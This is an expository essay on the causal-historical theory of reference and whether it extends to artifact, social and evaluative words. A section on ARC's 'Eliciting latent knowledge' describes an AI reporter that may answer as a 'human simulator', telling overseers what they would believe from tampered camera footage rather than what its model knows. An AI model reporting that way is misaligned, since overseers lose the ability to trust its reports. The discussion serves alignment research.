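# How artifact, social and evaluative words refer when there is no hidden essence to track

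## What is causal-historical reference, and why does an honest AI reporter raise it?

Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. The name "Barack Obama" stands for one man. A general word such as "gold" stands for many things, and philosophers call the set of things it truly applies to its extension. According to the causal-historical theory of reference, a word refers to whatever its use traces back to, through a chain of speakers who passed it on from a first act of naming. Later speakers can be badly wrong about the thing and still refer to it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory independently in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Both extended it from names of people to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", "water" and "tiger". On their view, such a word applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people use it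 for.

Gold has an atomic number, but it is much less clear what the underlying nature of a theft, a debt or an injury would be, even though people say true and false things about them every day. Philosophers disagree about whether the causal-historical theory of reference extends to such words. The answer matters to lawyers and doctors, because courts decide what counts as theft and clinics decide what counts as disease. It also matters to some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, who want a machine to report honestly, in human words, what its own model of the world contains.

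### Names and the chain of speakers

The older view, descriptivism, goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), descriptivists hold that a speaker associates a description with each name, and that the name refers to whatever uniquely fits that description. The view is appealing because it fits everyday conversation. If someone says that Boris likes to party and a listener asks which Boris, the speaker answers with a description, such as "the former prime minister", and that seems to settle who was meant.

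Kripke attacked the view in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970. The philosopher Michael Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers the argument from ignorance and error the most powerful of the several Kripke gave there. Someone who has overheard the name "Feynman" may know only that Feynman was a physicist or something. That description fits thousands of people, yet when this speaker asks "Who is Feynman?" the question is about Feynman. Speakers can also be wrong about the person they name. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man named Schmidt had done the work and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. If the description fixed the reference, everyone who says "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt, which Kripke thought was plainly wrong. There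 are real cases of such error too. Many people credit Giuseppe Peano with axioms that, as Kripke had heard, Richard Dedekind found first. Their belief is still about Peano, so it is false, even though it would be true of Dedekind.

Instead, a name's history connects it to its bearer. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone far down this chain refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him, even if they don't remember where the name came from. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

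Kripke acknowledged that his causal account of reference was not a finished theory. A causal chain may well connect "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to the saint. So some chains preserve reference and others lose it, and Kripke offered no exact test to tell them apart.

### From samples to kinds

For a general word, the first naming uses samples. Kripke imagined a somewhat artificial ceremony in which someone points to a heap of items and declares that gold is the substance in them, or at least in almost all of them. The "almost all" means that the naming still works if the heap includes a lump of fool's gold, which people can later throw out as never having been gold. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes a version of the theory in which the reference need not depend on a single ceremony, because later "groundings",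 further occasions of applying the word to samples, also help to fix it.

Call the samples to which people first or normally apply a word its paradigms. The theory then comes down to one rule:

*W applies to x if and only if x shares the nature of W's paradigms.*

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, stated the rule for water so that it covers possible situations as well as actual ones. Write "same-L" for the relation of being the same liquid:

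*For every possible world w and every x in w, x is water if and only if x bears same-L to the stuff we call "water" in the actual world.*

The theory depends on the last four words. If they were "in w" instead, "water" would refer in each possible world to whatever filled the lakes there. Putnam's version ties the standard to the samples around us, so nothing without their nature counts as water in any world.

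The word "gold" shows how little reference needs to depend on speakers' beliefs. Kripke imagined discovering that gold is really blue and only looks yellow because of an optical illusion caused by peculiar air around the mines. Newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Conversely, iron pyrites looks like gold to the untrained eye but is something else. A thing is gold because it is the element with atomic number 79, which nobody knew for most of the word's history.

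Putnam considered a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have told from gold by any method of his day, though a modern laboratory can. On Putnam's view, Archimedes would have called it gold and been wrong, because the Greek word had the same extension as the English one. Putnam thought Archimedes himself would have come to agree, which was his answer to the objection that this judges an ancient speaker by a foreign theory. Archimedes would have begun to doubt the piece if he were shown that it melted or conducted differently from other pieces he called gold, and he would have agreed that it was not gold once he was told about its structure. This is a guess about what Archimedes meant to refer to, and Putnam allowed that nobody can be certain of it for ancient Greek.

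Putnam's most famous case is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes the same as water and quenches thirst as well, and people there call it "water". In 1750, neither planet has the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have matching beliefs, feelings and interior monologues. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" still stands for H₂O and his double's stands for XYZ. Nothing in their heads accounts for the difference, so what a word means must depend partly on things outside the speaker's mind. Philosophers call this view externalism.

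What a word refers to can also depend on other people. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which somebody could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, a person can buy and wear a gold ring while relying on a jeweller to know what gold is. Deference is this readiness to let other people, or the facts, decide what one's own word applies to.

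The evidence consists largely of verdicts on imaginary cases. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* describes the Twin Earth verdict as the standard intuition among philosophers of language. Experiments are needed to find out whether other speakers share it.

### Two conditions and a difficulty about samples

The rule gives a definite answer only when two conditions hold. First, all or nearly all of the paradigms must share an underlying nature. Second, that nature must determine what the word applies to whatever speakers believe, even in cases they would have classified differently.

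Either condition can fail without the other. Jade has no common nature, since the word covers two minerals, jadeite (a compound of sodium and aluminium) and nephrite (calcium, magnesium and iron), which happen to have the same texture. The word remained perfectly usable. Putnam saw a range of such cases among diseases. Tuberculosis has a single underlying cause, while the typical cases of some other diseases have only a cluster of symptoms in common. He held that superficial features determine what a word refers to when the samples have no hidden structure in common, or so many that the idea becomes irrelevant. Kripke left the outcome more open, saying that speakers who found two substances in the original heap might say there were two kinds of gold, or might drop the word.

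The other failure is easier to overlook. A shared nature helps determine what a word refers to only if speakers use the word to track that nature. Suppose every weed in a garden happened to belong to one species. The weeds would share a fairly deep nature, but the gardener would still call the next unwanted plant a weed, whatever its species. Putnam noticed that people don't always use "water" to track a shared nature either. Someone who drank XYZ and washed in it might call it water without caring about its formula.

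Even where both conditions hold, a difficulty remains because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. An echidna is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so a person who points at one and says "that kind of thing" has not yet said which kind. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because something must make it the case that the namer picks out the animal *as* an echidna. Kripke discussed an early form of the problem from Peter Geach. Pointing at Nixon could equally well be pointing at his nose, so Geach thought that the namer must have a general term such as "man" in mind. Kripke replied that the general term might turn out to be false of the thing. For example, Lot could have named his guests while believing they were men, when they were in fact angels.

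That reply is a problem for the hybrid view, a popular compromise which says that the namer needs both samples and a true description of what sort of thing they are. If "cat" needed the description "animal", then discovering that the creatures we feed are demons would mean there had never been any cats. Kripke thought instead that cats would have turned out to be demons. The hybrid view also threatens a regress, because "animal" must have got its own reference somehow.

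For Putnam, what a word refers to depends partly on human interests. Two liquids stand in the same-L relation if they agree in *important* physical properties, and what is important varies with the purpose, so the contents of Lake Michigan are water for one purpose and too impure for another. Defenders of a purely causal theory try to leave interests out by proposing that a word refers to whichever property explains most of the features people notice in the samples. Being a cat explains the whiskers, the hunting and most of the other features, whereas being a mammal explains only a few of them. This works well for cats and gold, but it presupposes that there is one such property.

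### The SmartVault

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described an AI version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their example is a SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond using sensors and machinery, with an AI running the machinery. At the AI's core is a predictor, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. People judge from the predicted footage whether the outcome is good.

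The weakness is that a plan can produce good footage through tampering, for example by swapping the diamond for a fake or putting a false picture in front of the lens. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from such a plan must represent the tampering somewhere in its workings, even though the footage doesn't show it. ARC proposes training a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

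People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two quite different reporters would score perfectly when trained on those answers. The direct translator reports what the predictor's model implies about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers agree as long as the person would be right, but differ when a plan is clever enough to fool everyone, which is when the diamond's owner needs the truth. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

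In an easy case, it is clear how to translate. Suppose a person's picture of the world has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor instead has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match its location.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for ways to improve the training labels. The people might operate the vault themselves and try to fool one another. AI assistants might teach them more science. Finally, they might adopt whatever new model of the world best predicts the footage. But that model may have no place for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the old labels and change what they track, which is worse if nobody notices. This is called ontology mismatch, where the AI's model divides the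 world into different things and properties from the ones people use. An AI might model atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast the course of a society from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. ARC worried most about messier mismatches, in which the model's parts don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

Christiano and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they couldn't precisely specify what would make a translation out of such a model the right one, or even say why a right one should exist. Their rough idea was that the predictor's model and the human picture each correspond somehow to the world, and an honest reporter would join the two correspondences. They added that a better philosophical understanding of this might be one way to attack the problem, though perhaps not a necessary one.

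An honest AI reporter needs an account of how human words correspond to the world, and the causal-historical theory of reference seems well suited to provide one. In principle, one could locate within the predictor's model the stones that people have called diamonds, identify the nature they share, and check whether the object on the pedestal has it, even if the model has no variable labelled "diamond". Under this theory, a reporter that simulated Archimedes would be wrong to call the odd piece of metal gold, and a direct translator would correctly deny that it is gold.

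Putnam's externalism fits ARC's problem because he was working on a similar one. Fonseca (2015), in *Sobre o externalismo semântico de Hilary Putnam*, traces the view to Putnam's defence of scientific realism from 1959 on. Some philosophers of science had suggested that a new theory brings a new ontology, so that scientists before and after a revolution are not discussing the same things. Putnam wanted "length" and "temperature" to keep their reference while the theories changed, so that later science could count as better knowledge of the same world. In ARC's problem, the predictor takes the place of the later science.

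With a correct account of reference, engineers would know which answers are true, but they would still have to train a machine to give them. ARC illustrates the difficulty with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The imaginary people in ARC's example see only the number of live cells in large regions, and they talk about "objects" that are exact patterns of cells, so the right translation is never in doubt. Yet the translator has to store every cell of every pattern, and for large enough patterns that can take more memory and computing time than simulating the people. A training method that rewarded simplicity or speed could then pick the wrong reporter.

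### The missing diamond

To extend the vault story to the other words, suppose a diamond leaves the vault one night. The predictor models the episode as positions of bits of matter, keystrokes at the vault's terminal and entries in a ledger, with no variable for diamonds, thefts, owners or harms. The people in charge ask the reporter six questions: Is it diamond? Is it in the vault? Was it stolen? Whose is it? Was anyone harmed? Is it safe?

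"Is it diamond?" suits the theory well. The paradigm samples share a nature, carbon atoms in a particular crystal lattice, which existed for centuries before anyone could describe it. A glass copy lacks that nature, so it isn't diamond, however much it looks like one. A minor qua problem remains, because the samples are also carbon, as is the graphite in a pencil, and the theory has to say which of these kinds the word refers to. There is a principled reason to choose the kind defined by the lattice, since the lattice explains the samples' hardness and sparkle and being carbon does not.

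To answer "Is it in the vault?", the stone's position is easy to determine, but what "vault" refers to is harder, because builders make vaults from steel, concrete or bare rock, which have no chemistry in common (though Putnam held that even "pencil" refers the way "gold" does).

An insurer would first ask who owned the diamond and whether it was stolen, sold, lent or collected by its owner. The stone could take the same path through the door in all four cases. They differ in who had agreed to what, and under which rules. The keystrokes and the ledger are evidence about this, but a clerk can enter the wrong name and a thief can type the right code. Ownership leaves no mark on the stone, so two diamonds could match atom for atom and belong to different people.

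Whether something is harmed or safe depends on standards as well as facts. The physical facts settle whether a guard's wrist is broken. But whether a guard is harmed when she loses her job over the robbery, or an insurer when it pays the claim, also depends on what counts as a setback and what baseline it is measured against. Similarly, a diamond in a robber's pocket is safe from fire and scratches but not from being sold in another country. ARC set such puzzles aside by considering only questions with unambiguous answers.

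For artifact, social and evaluative words, the condition most in doubt is that an underlying nature determines what a word applies to, whatever speakers believe. People's beliefs about diamonds are only evidence about diamonds, so a reporter that merely simulates those beliefs is plainly at fault. But if what counts as theft or harm depends in part on what people have agreed or would judge, then some human attitudes are among the facts to report, and an honest reporter has to model them to answer at all.

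## Do words for artifacts refer through a hidden nature?

Many philosophers who accept the causal-historical theory for "gold" doubt that it extends to words for artifacts (things people make on purpose), such as "vault". Putnam used the example of pencils to argue that it does, in a few pages that philosophers still dispute.

### Pencils that turn out to be alive

On the traditional account, a pencil is by definition an artifact whose standard purpose is writing. Anyone who understands the word knows this, so no discovery could show it to be false. Putnam replied with an example from the philosopher Rogers Albritton. Suppose people cut pencils open, look at them under an electron microscope and find nerves and other organs. They then see pencils spawn and the offspring grow to full size. Nobody has ever manufactured a pencil, and the lettering on the side is perhaps a form of camouflage.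 Putnam thought we would say that pencils had turned out to be organisms. If we can imagine this, then it isn't true by definition that pencils are artifacts.

Putnam then imagined ordinary factory-made pencils on Earth and the organisms only on Twin Earth. Visitors from Earth who learned the truth would probably say that the "pencils" there weren't really pencils. The organisms are the same in both stories but count as pencils only in the first, because the local samples differ. He had found the same pattern with "water" and concluded that "pencil" also refers to whatever shares the nature of the normal local examples.

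Stephen Schwartz, who became the main critic of this extension, replied in 1978 that the discovery on Earth proves very little. According to Diego Marconi's *Pencils Have a Point* (2013), Schwartz's reason was that the organisms still look like pencils and still write, so someone who applies "pencil" by description will go on applying it to them unless the description includes "artifact", which it need not. But this reply addresses only half of Putnam's example. If the description leaves out "artifact", the organisms on Twin Earth fit it too, and the visitors should call them pencils. If it includes "artifact", the visitors are right not to, but the people on Earth are wrong to say that pencils are organisms. So a descriptivist has to reject one of the two verdicts. The one about Twin Earth is probably easier to give up, since a visitor who wrote with one of the creatures might well call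 it a pencil.

Irene Olivero (2021), in *'Pencil', 'Water', 'Christianity'*, raises a different objection. If the pencils on Earth turned out to be organisms, "pencil" would have been a word for a species all along. The story therefore shows that people could be wrong about what kind of word they are using, but it doesn't answer the original question of how the word works if pencils really are artifacts.

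Putnam himself was not certain. He admitted that a definition was more plausible for "pencil" than for "cat", and that people who made the discovery might say that there were no pencils in the world. He thought only that the natural-kind sense was predominant. He did not explain what the nature of a pencil would be, and Schwartz thought it had none. In a passage that Andrea Bianchi (2022) quotes in *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, Schwartz compared pencils, chairs and lamps to water as it would be if the stuff in the lakes had no common chemistry. Unlike with water, nobody ever supposed that pencils had a hidden nature.

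### The doorstop called "glug"

In 1980, Hilary Kornblith argued against the assumption that speakers need a description to refer to a kind of thing. In his example, a Martian anthropologist finds a doorstop, has no idea what it is for, and names its kind "glug". Kornblith claims that the Martian thereby refers to doorstops without knowing anything that is true of all doorstops and only doorstops. The speaker has to be an outsider because a community that makes doorstops would almost certainly know what they are for.

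Marconi supposes that the Martian's first doorstop was an iron block and that the Martian then finds a doorstop that is a wooden wedge. The Martian has no reason to call the wedge a glug, but might use the name for heavy blocks that have never been near a door. An interpreter watching the Martian would translate "glug" as "heavy block of about this size". Kornblith could reply that the Martian is making mistakes, like a visitor from Twin Earth in 1750 who thinks our lakes are full of the liquid from home. But samples at home have already fixed what the visitor's word refers to. The iron block belongs to several kinds, including doorstops, weights and primitive weapons, and nothing the Martian does or intends picks out doorstops.

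This is the qua problem again, and it is harder for artifacts than for animals. Some realists about natural kinds accept a principle, set out in *Externalism without Essentialism*, that a thing can belong to two natural kinds only if one contains the other. So the kinds a cat belongs to are nested, unlike those of a doorstop, which cut across one another. If the Martian chose the kind that explains most of the block's features, "glug" would most likely mean iron, since being iron explains the weight, hardness and rust.

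Perhaps the Martian meant to name whatever kind the makers had in mind. Marconi compares the Martian to an archaeologist who digs up an unfamiliar object and uses "flust" for whatever the ancient people took it to be. This works only because the archaeologist defers to those people's conception of the object without yet knowing what it was. In practice, archaeologists tend to choose names such as "Costa Rica stone spheres", which pick out a set of finds and leave open what kind of thing they are.

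Kornblith returned to the subject in 2007 with an argument from the division of linguistic labour. Many people can talk about rheostats or Chippendale furniture without being able to describe them well enough to single them out, because they rely on others who can. This is a good argument against any theory on which every speaker must know the right description. However, Olivero points out that it doesn't establish Putnam's kind of externalism. In Putnam's theory, the experts investigate something already settled, and they can all be wrong about it, as everyone was about water's composition before modern chemistry. If the experts' usage settles what "rheostat" applies to, they can't all be wrong, and reference still depends on a description, though the community holds it rather than each speaker.

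### Alien devices and real pencils

In 1982 James Nelson tried to repair Putnam's example. Schwartz could say that the organisms fitted the description because they could still write, so Nelson imagined pencils that never wrote anything. In his story, pencils are devices that aliens planted on Earth to manipulate us, and everyone who seemed to write with one was under a collective illusion. Nelson held that "pencil" had referred to these devices all along and would still do so after the discovery. If he was right, people could be wrong even in thinking that pencils are for writing.

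Marconi doubts that the story is coherent. If no pencil ever left a mark, then many notes were never taken and many documents were never signed. Or perhaps the marks were an illusion too, but then so many of people's beliefs are false that we can no longer learn anything about pencils in particular from the example.

Schwartz had a better answer, which he had been working out since 1978. After the discovery, people would still want something to write with, so they would put graphite into wooden cylinders and say that they finally had real pencils. Marconi calls this the persistence of descriptions. Speakers still use the description to apply the word, even though it has proved false of every sample. By contrast, in Kripke's story, where gold turns out to be blue, someone who produced a metal that really was yellow would not have produced the first real gold.

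Marconi's explanation is that people make artifacts to meet needs, and the needs remain when a particular object fails to meet them. If cats turned out to be robots from Mars, nobody could make an animal that fitted the old description, so we would have to say either that cats are robots or that there are no cats. But if chairs turned out to be holograms, a carpenter could soon make something to sit on. A causal theorist could object that the carpenter has made a new kind of thing and given it an old name. Marconi answers that we would have no reason to introduce a new name, because the furniture does what people had always wanted chairs to do. He concedes that this may look like setting one group of intuitions against another, and rests his case on the contrast with cats.

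Putnam had drawn a similar line. He allowed that if cats were a collective hallucination, like pink elephants, it would be correct to say that there had never been any. Robot cats would still be real things that behave like cats and keep people company, so most of what people believe about cats would be true of them. Nelson's devices, by contrast, never did the one thing people wanted from a pencil. Whether a word still applies after a discovery therefore seems to depend on how much of the description remains true, which is hard to explain if a shared nature alone determines what the word applies to.

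### Material, function and copying

Even so, artifacts might have a less obvious nature. It is unlikely to be their material, since there are spoons of iron, aluminium, silver and gold. A feature that every existing example shares is not enough either. If all the paintbrushes in the world had synthetic bristles, a brush with natural bristles would still be a paintbrush, as such brushes were in the past.

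Function looks more promising, but the word has several meanings. It can mean what an object is able to do, what people use it to do, or what has led people to keep producing objects like it, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls its proper function. For a pencil, all three are the same, since it can leave graphite on paper, people use it to do that, and factories make pencils because they do that. In other cases they differ, as in an example Marconi borrows from Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas. Before 1950, manufacturers produced aspirin because it relieved pain, whereas they now also produce it to prevent blood clots. If proper function were the nature of aspirin, an old tablet and a new one would have different natures, but people call both aspirin.

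Aspirin is an awkward example, though, because it has a chemical nature, and the word may have stayed the same because the compound did. Telephones are a better example. Their inventor designed them as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, and people only later discovered that they were good for talking over long distances. Mobile phones have a different shape from the telephones of a century ago and work on different physical principles, but people still call them phones. Other things, such as cups and mugs, share a function but not a name.

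Later work also challenges the view that function defines artifact kinds. Tim Juvshik (2021), in *Function essentialism about artifacts*, argues that a shared function does not determine which artifact kind a thing belongs to. Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2024) distinguish two meanings of "artifactual function" and conclude that some artifacts have no such function.

Nelson proposed that the nature of an artifact combines structure with function. Ovens all cook food, but they burn wood, coal or gas, or use electricity or microwaves, so the list of permitted structures is already long. Suppose someone managed to write it down. The next inventor could still produce a cooker that had some of the listed features and lacked others, and whether people called it an oven might depend on how the company chose to sell it. Marconi notes that Italians call a hand processor a *frullatore a immersione*,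 an immersion blender, while English introduced a new name. (In fact many English speakers do say "hand blender", which rather supports his point that usage could go either way.)

Crawford Elder's copied kinds are more carefully defined. Members of a copied kind share a shape, a proper function, and what Elder calls a historically proper placement, roughly the setting in which earlier copies did their work. Requiring all three rules out many of the counterexamples to defining kinds by function alone. An Eames chair, for example, has a distinctive shape, which manufacturers reproduce because earlier Eames chairs served their owners well in homes and offices. But Elder doesn't extend the account to broad kinds such as chairs and tables, whose members have too little in common. So although the account may fit "Eames chair", it doesn't cover most everyday artifact words, which are broad like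 "chair".

### Makers and users

Amie Thomasson looks to makers' minds for what artifacts have in common. Thomasson (2003) argues that a realist can accept kinds whose natures depend on human beliefs and practices, as long as some other kinds don't depend on them. As the metaphysician Kathrin Koslicki states Thomasson's condition, something belongs to an artifact kind K only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. To have that intention, a maker needs a substantive idea of what Ks are, and it must largely match the idea that earlier makers had, if there were any.

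Thomasson (2007) applies this to reference. She argues that the makers' concept helps to constitute the kind, so the makers can't be completely wrong about what belongs to it, although customers can. She denies that this is descriptivism, because an ordinary speaker need not know any description that singles out the kind. Marconi thinks the difference is small, because the makers' knowledge is available in patents, textbooks and engineering courses. The community as a whole therefore has the description, and the view no longer allows that everyone might be wrong.

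He also thinks that users matter more than makers. In Nelson's story, the aliens made the old pencils. If the makers' concept determined what counts as a pencil, a pencil would be a device for manipulating humans, and the wooden cylinders that people made afterwards could not be pencils. Yet people would call them pencils. In a less fanciful case, the word "telephone" came to follow how callers used the instrument, not what its designer wanted it for. Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, likewise argues that Thomasson and others exaggerate the role of an artifact's creator.

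Makers also probably don't need much of a concept of what they make. *The semantics of artifactual words*, a reply to Marconi, gives the example of the first stylus. An Egyptian scribe tells a craftsman what shape and material he wants. The craftsman can't read and has little idea what the thing is for, but he sees that other scribes will buy it and starts making copies. He is surely making styluses. Thomasson could say that the copies derive from the scribe's concept, but then the concept that matters can belong to someone in the object's history other than its maker.

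### Function and point

Studying an artifact closely might not be enough to find out what it is. D. Putman (not Hilary Putnam) suggested in 1982 that an alien anthropologist could discover necessary truths about our tools by examining them. Marconi agrees that the anthropologist would learn a lot, for instance that spoons are solid. But suppose the alien's species doesn't eat through the mouth. It might watch people using forks and conclude that they were performing a ritual, which, like prayer, was sometimes done alone. The alien would have to learn about human beings to correct this mistake, because more research on forks would not help.

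The alien has missed what Marconi calls the point of a fork, which is the part it plays in people's lives. Even a simple artifact has a point that goes beyond its function. Someone could know that pencils leave graphite on paper, and that factories make them and people use them for this, without knowing why anyone would choose a pencil over a pen. People choose pencils because the marks rub out, and they want this because they change their minds and don't like to waste paper. The function of reading glasses is to bring near objects into focus, but much of their point is that modern life requires so much reading. Someone who knew that chairs are for sitting on, but not that a chair can be ugly or clash with the curtains, would also be missing something.

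Marconi holds that an artifact's point, meaning the purpose it serves in people's lives, governs the use of artifact words more than form or function does. This explains why a description can stay in use even when it no longer applies to any of the objects it was supposed to describe, as in the story of the alien pencils. But point doesn't give artifacts a nature either, because some languages treat armchairs and ordinary chairs as different kinds of thing even though they serve much the same purposes.

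### Three classes of artifact word

Marconi concludes that no single theory fits all artifact words. Some work like "gold". Anything that is acetylsalicylic acid is aspirin, even if trademark law restricts who can sell it under that name. People made bronze and gunpowder long before anyone understood chemistry, so an entire community, including the makers, can be ignorant of what such a substance is. Words for genetically modified organisms also work like "gold". If explorers found the exact DNA of one on a distant planet, Marconi would say that the same organism had arisen there naturally.

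Most common artifact words, such as "chair", "boat", "car" and "oven", are what he calls family names, after Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word covers may resemble one another in various ways without all sharing any one feature. An English dictionary defines an armchair as a chair with armrests, but in French a *fauteuil* is not a *chaise*, and in Italian a *poltrona* is not a *sedia*. If chairs had a hidden nature, either English speakers or French and Italian speakers would be wrong about whether armchairs share it. It is much more likely that they all noticed the same similarities and differences but drew the boundaries of their words in different places. Authorities can draw a sharper boundary when they need one, as the European Union has done for many products, but this seldom changes how people talk outside law and commerce. "Vault" is probably a family name too, since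 strongrooms, walk-in safes and fortified cellars resemble one another in different respects.

For a few artifact words, a description does determine what the word applies to. A 1968 patent specifies the Pearsall mousetrap, and nothing counts as one unless it fits the specification. A trap that fits is a Pearsall mousetrap even if its maker intends to catch beetles with it or sell it as a souvenir. The whole community could be wrong about what the patent requires only if everyone had misread or ignored it.

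Marconi puts "screwdriver" in this class as well, though in this case ordinary speakers know the description. Someone who thinks dolphins are fish can still talk about dolphins and defer to a biologist, but someone who doesn't know what screwdrivers are for hasn't learned the word. If archaeologists found objects shaped like screwdrivers in the ruins of a lost civilisation, they could tell that the objects would turn screws, but they would have to know what the people had wanted them for to tell whether they *were* screwdrivers.

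### The case for treating all nouns alike

Bianchi rejects this division of words. He defends a principle he calls semantic uniformity, that words of the same grammatical category should have the same kind of semantics. It would be strange if the names of people worked differently from the names of lakes, and he thinks it would be just as strange if "tiger" worked differently from "pencil". So the burden of proof is on those who want to treat the two words differently.

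He grants Schwartz that pencils have no hidden nature, but denies that this matters. On his account, a general word names a kind, just as "Feynman" names a man. By a kind he means only a grouping that somebody found interesting enough to name, however superficial. People can introduce the name by pointing to samples, as they may have done with "tiger", or by giving a description, as chemists might name an element they have predicted but not yet found. If artifact words more often start with a description, that is because inventors can describe a thing before it exists.

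Bianchi also quotes Tyler Burge, who argued that a pattern in the world is no less real because people notice it only for their own purposes. Once someone has made an amplifier, it is an amplifier no matter how anyone regards it.

This is a good defence of uniformity, but it gives up the idea that made the causal-historical theory informative about gold, which was that a few samples and the facts of chemistry are enough to settle new cases. If any grouping will do, the samples can't settle new cases until something selects the grouping, and the iron block belonged to many groupings that someone might have found interesting. Bianchi acknowledges in a footnote that the qua problem is perhaps the biggest one still to solve. Devitt and Sterelny, who would like the causal theory to cover as much as possible, thought that Putnam went "way too far" with artifacts. Even names for living things may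 not all work alike. Devitt and Porter (2024), in *Two sorts of biological kind terms*, tested the hypothesis that the reference of "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle" is purely causal-historical while that of "rice" also depends on a description.

*The semantics of artifactual words* makes a bolder attempt to find a shared nature in the history of artifacts. Biologists no longer think a species has an essence, since no trait, not even a stretch of DNA, belongs to all its members and to nothing else. But two animals belong to the same species only if they share ancestors. An exact duplicate of a tiger on Twin Earth would not be a tiger, because it isn't related to ours. The paper proposes that artifacts have ancestors too, because makers copy earlier examples and intend the result to be another of the same kind. Most speakers know little of this history, so they might not know what makes something a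 pencil.

One of the paper's arguments concerns a device on Twin Earth that is physically identical to a hand processor. According to the argument, if the device is a hand processor, it is what Italians call a *frullatore a immersione*, and therefore a *frullatore*. *Frullatore* translates as "blender", and a hand processor is not a blender, so the device can't be a hand processor. But the same steps would prove that the hand processors in our own kitchens aren't hand processors. The error is in the translation, because "blender" and *frullatore* don't cover quite the same things.

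The comparison with species is more persuasive, but common ancestry is at best a necessary condition, as the paper says. A smartphone shares ancestors with both old telephones and computers. An inventor might intend to make just another blender, but the sales department and the public might decide it was something new. So history can rule out a coincidental duplicate, if we agree that it should, but people still decide how far a design can change before it needs another name.

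Kelemen and Carey (2007) argue that people's concepts of artifacts have a causal-explanatory structure and function in everyday life very much as concepts of natural kinds do. This could be true even if artifacts had no hidden nature, because people can reason as though a deeper cause explained an object's features without always using that cause to decide whether the word applies.

### Rules that leave room for decisions

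Olivero wants a single account for all kind words too, but she thinks Putnam's theory is wrong even for "water". In her doctoral thesis, *On the Semantics of Artifactual and Social Kind Terms*, she attributes the error to his assumption that there are facts about what is necessary for us to discover. She prefers Thomasson's modal normativism. On this view, the statement that water must be H₂O expresses a rule for using the word "water", rather than describing a special sort of fact. Stating the rule in this form helps to correct people who misuse the word.

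Such rules can depend on facts that speakers don't know. The rule for "water" might be to apply the word to whatever has the same microstructure as the samples, provided that they share one. Chemists then discover what the word applies to, but speakers supplied the rule, including the choice of microstructure rather than, say, place of origin. Olivero calls this a hybrid theory because a description determines at least the broad category of thing, and often which properties are relevant, while investigation determines the rest.

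The rule for "pencil" presumably applies only if the samples are artifacts. If they turn out to be organisms, speakers have to decide whether to keep calling them pencils. This would explain why Putnam found it acceptable to say either that pencils are organisms or that there are no pencils. Olivero regards many of the disputes as metalinguistic negotiations, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell's term for disagreements about how people ought to use a word.

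The hybrid theory fits nearly all the examples, partly because it predicts little about the hard ones. Whatever people ended up saying about the living pencils, Olivero could call it their decision. But that may be right if the question had no answer before they decided. Güngör (2023) reaches a related view from metaphysics, arguing that there are several correct ways to sort things into artifact kinds, as some philosophers of biology hold for species.

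To say whether the missing diamond is in a vault, a reporter needs information about where the walls are and which structures the people who build and use vaults count as vaults, but not about a hidden nature of vaults. Those are facts about the world, even though some are facts about people. But suppose the owner had knocked a hole through to the cellar next door, the diamond was in the cellar, and nobody had considered whether the cellar was now part of the vault. The reporter could describe exactly where the diamond was, but "Is it in the vault?" might have no correct answer until somebody decided whether the cellar counted.

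## Can speakers be wrong about what a social category is?

A social kind is a category that exists because of human practices, such as money, sheriffs or landlords. People can live for a long time with practices they misunderstand, so they may be mistaken about what such a category is even though they made it. In *What Are We Talking About?*, Sally Haslanger (2005) argues that words for social kinds can work much as "gold" does, with social science taking the place of chemistry.

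One of Haslanger's examples comes from her son's school, where a pupil who arrives after the 8:25 bell is officially tardy. One Wednesday when they were running late, her son told her not to worry. His teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after first period on Wednesdays, so nobody was ever tardy. Haslanger calls the school's definition the manifest concept (the one people state) and the teacher's way of marking pupils the operative concept (the one people apply). Her son knew the two differed, but she is more interested in cases where nobody has noticed the difference.

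### Types without essences

Haslanger generalises Putnam's rule to find out what people are really talking about. A word refers to whatever belongs to the same *objective type* as its paradigms, even if no one can say what puts a thing in that type. A type is a group of things unified by similarity, and this unity comes in degrees. The things on her desk form a weak type because they share only a location, while a sufficiently random collection isn't a type at all. High-school graduates form a social type, and people exactly six feet tall form a natural one.

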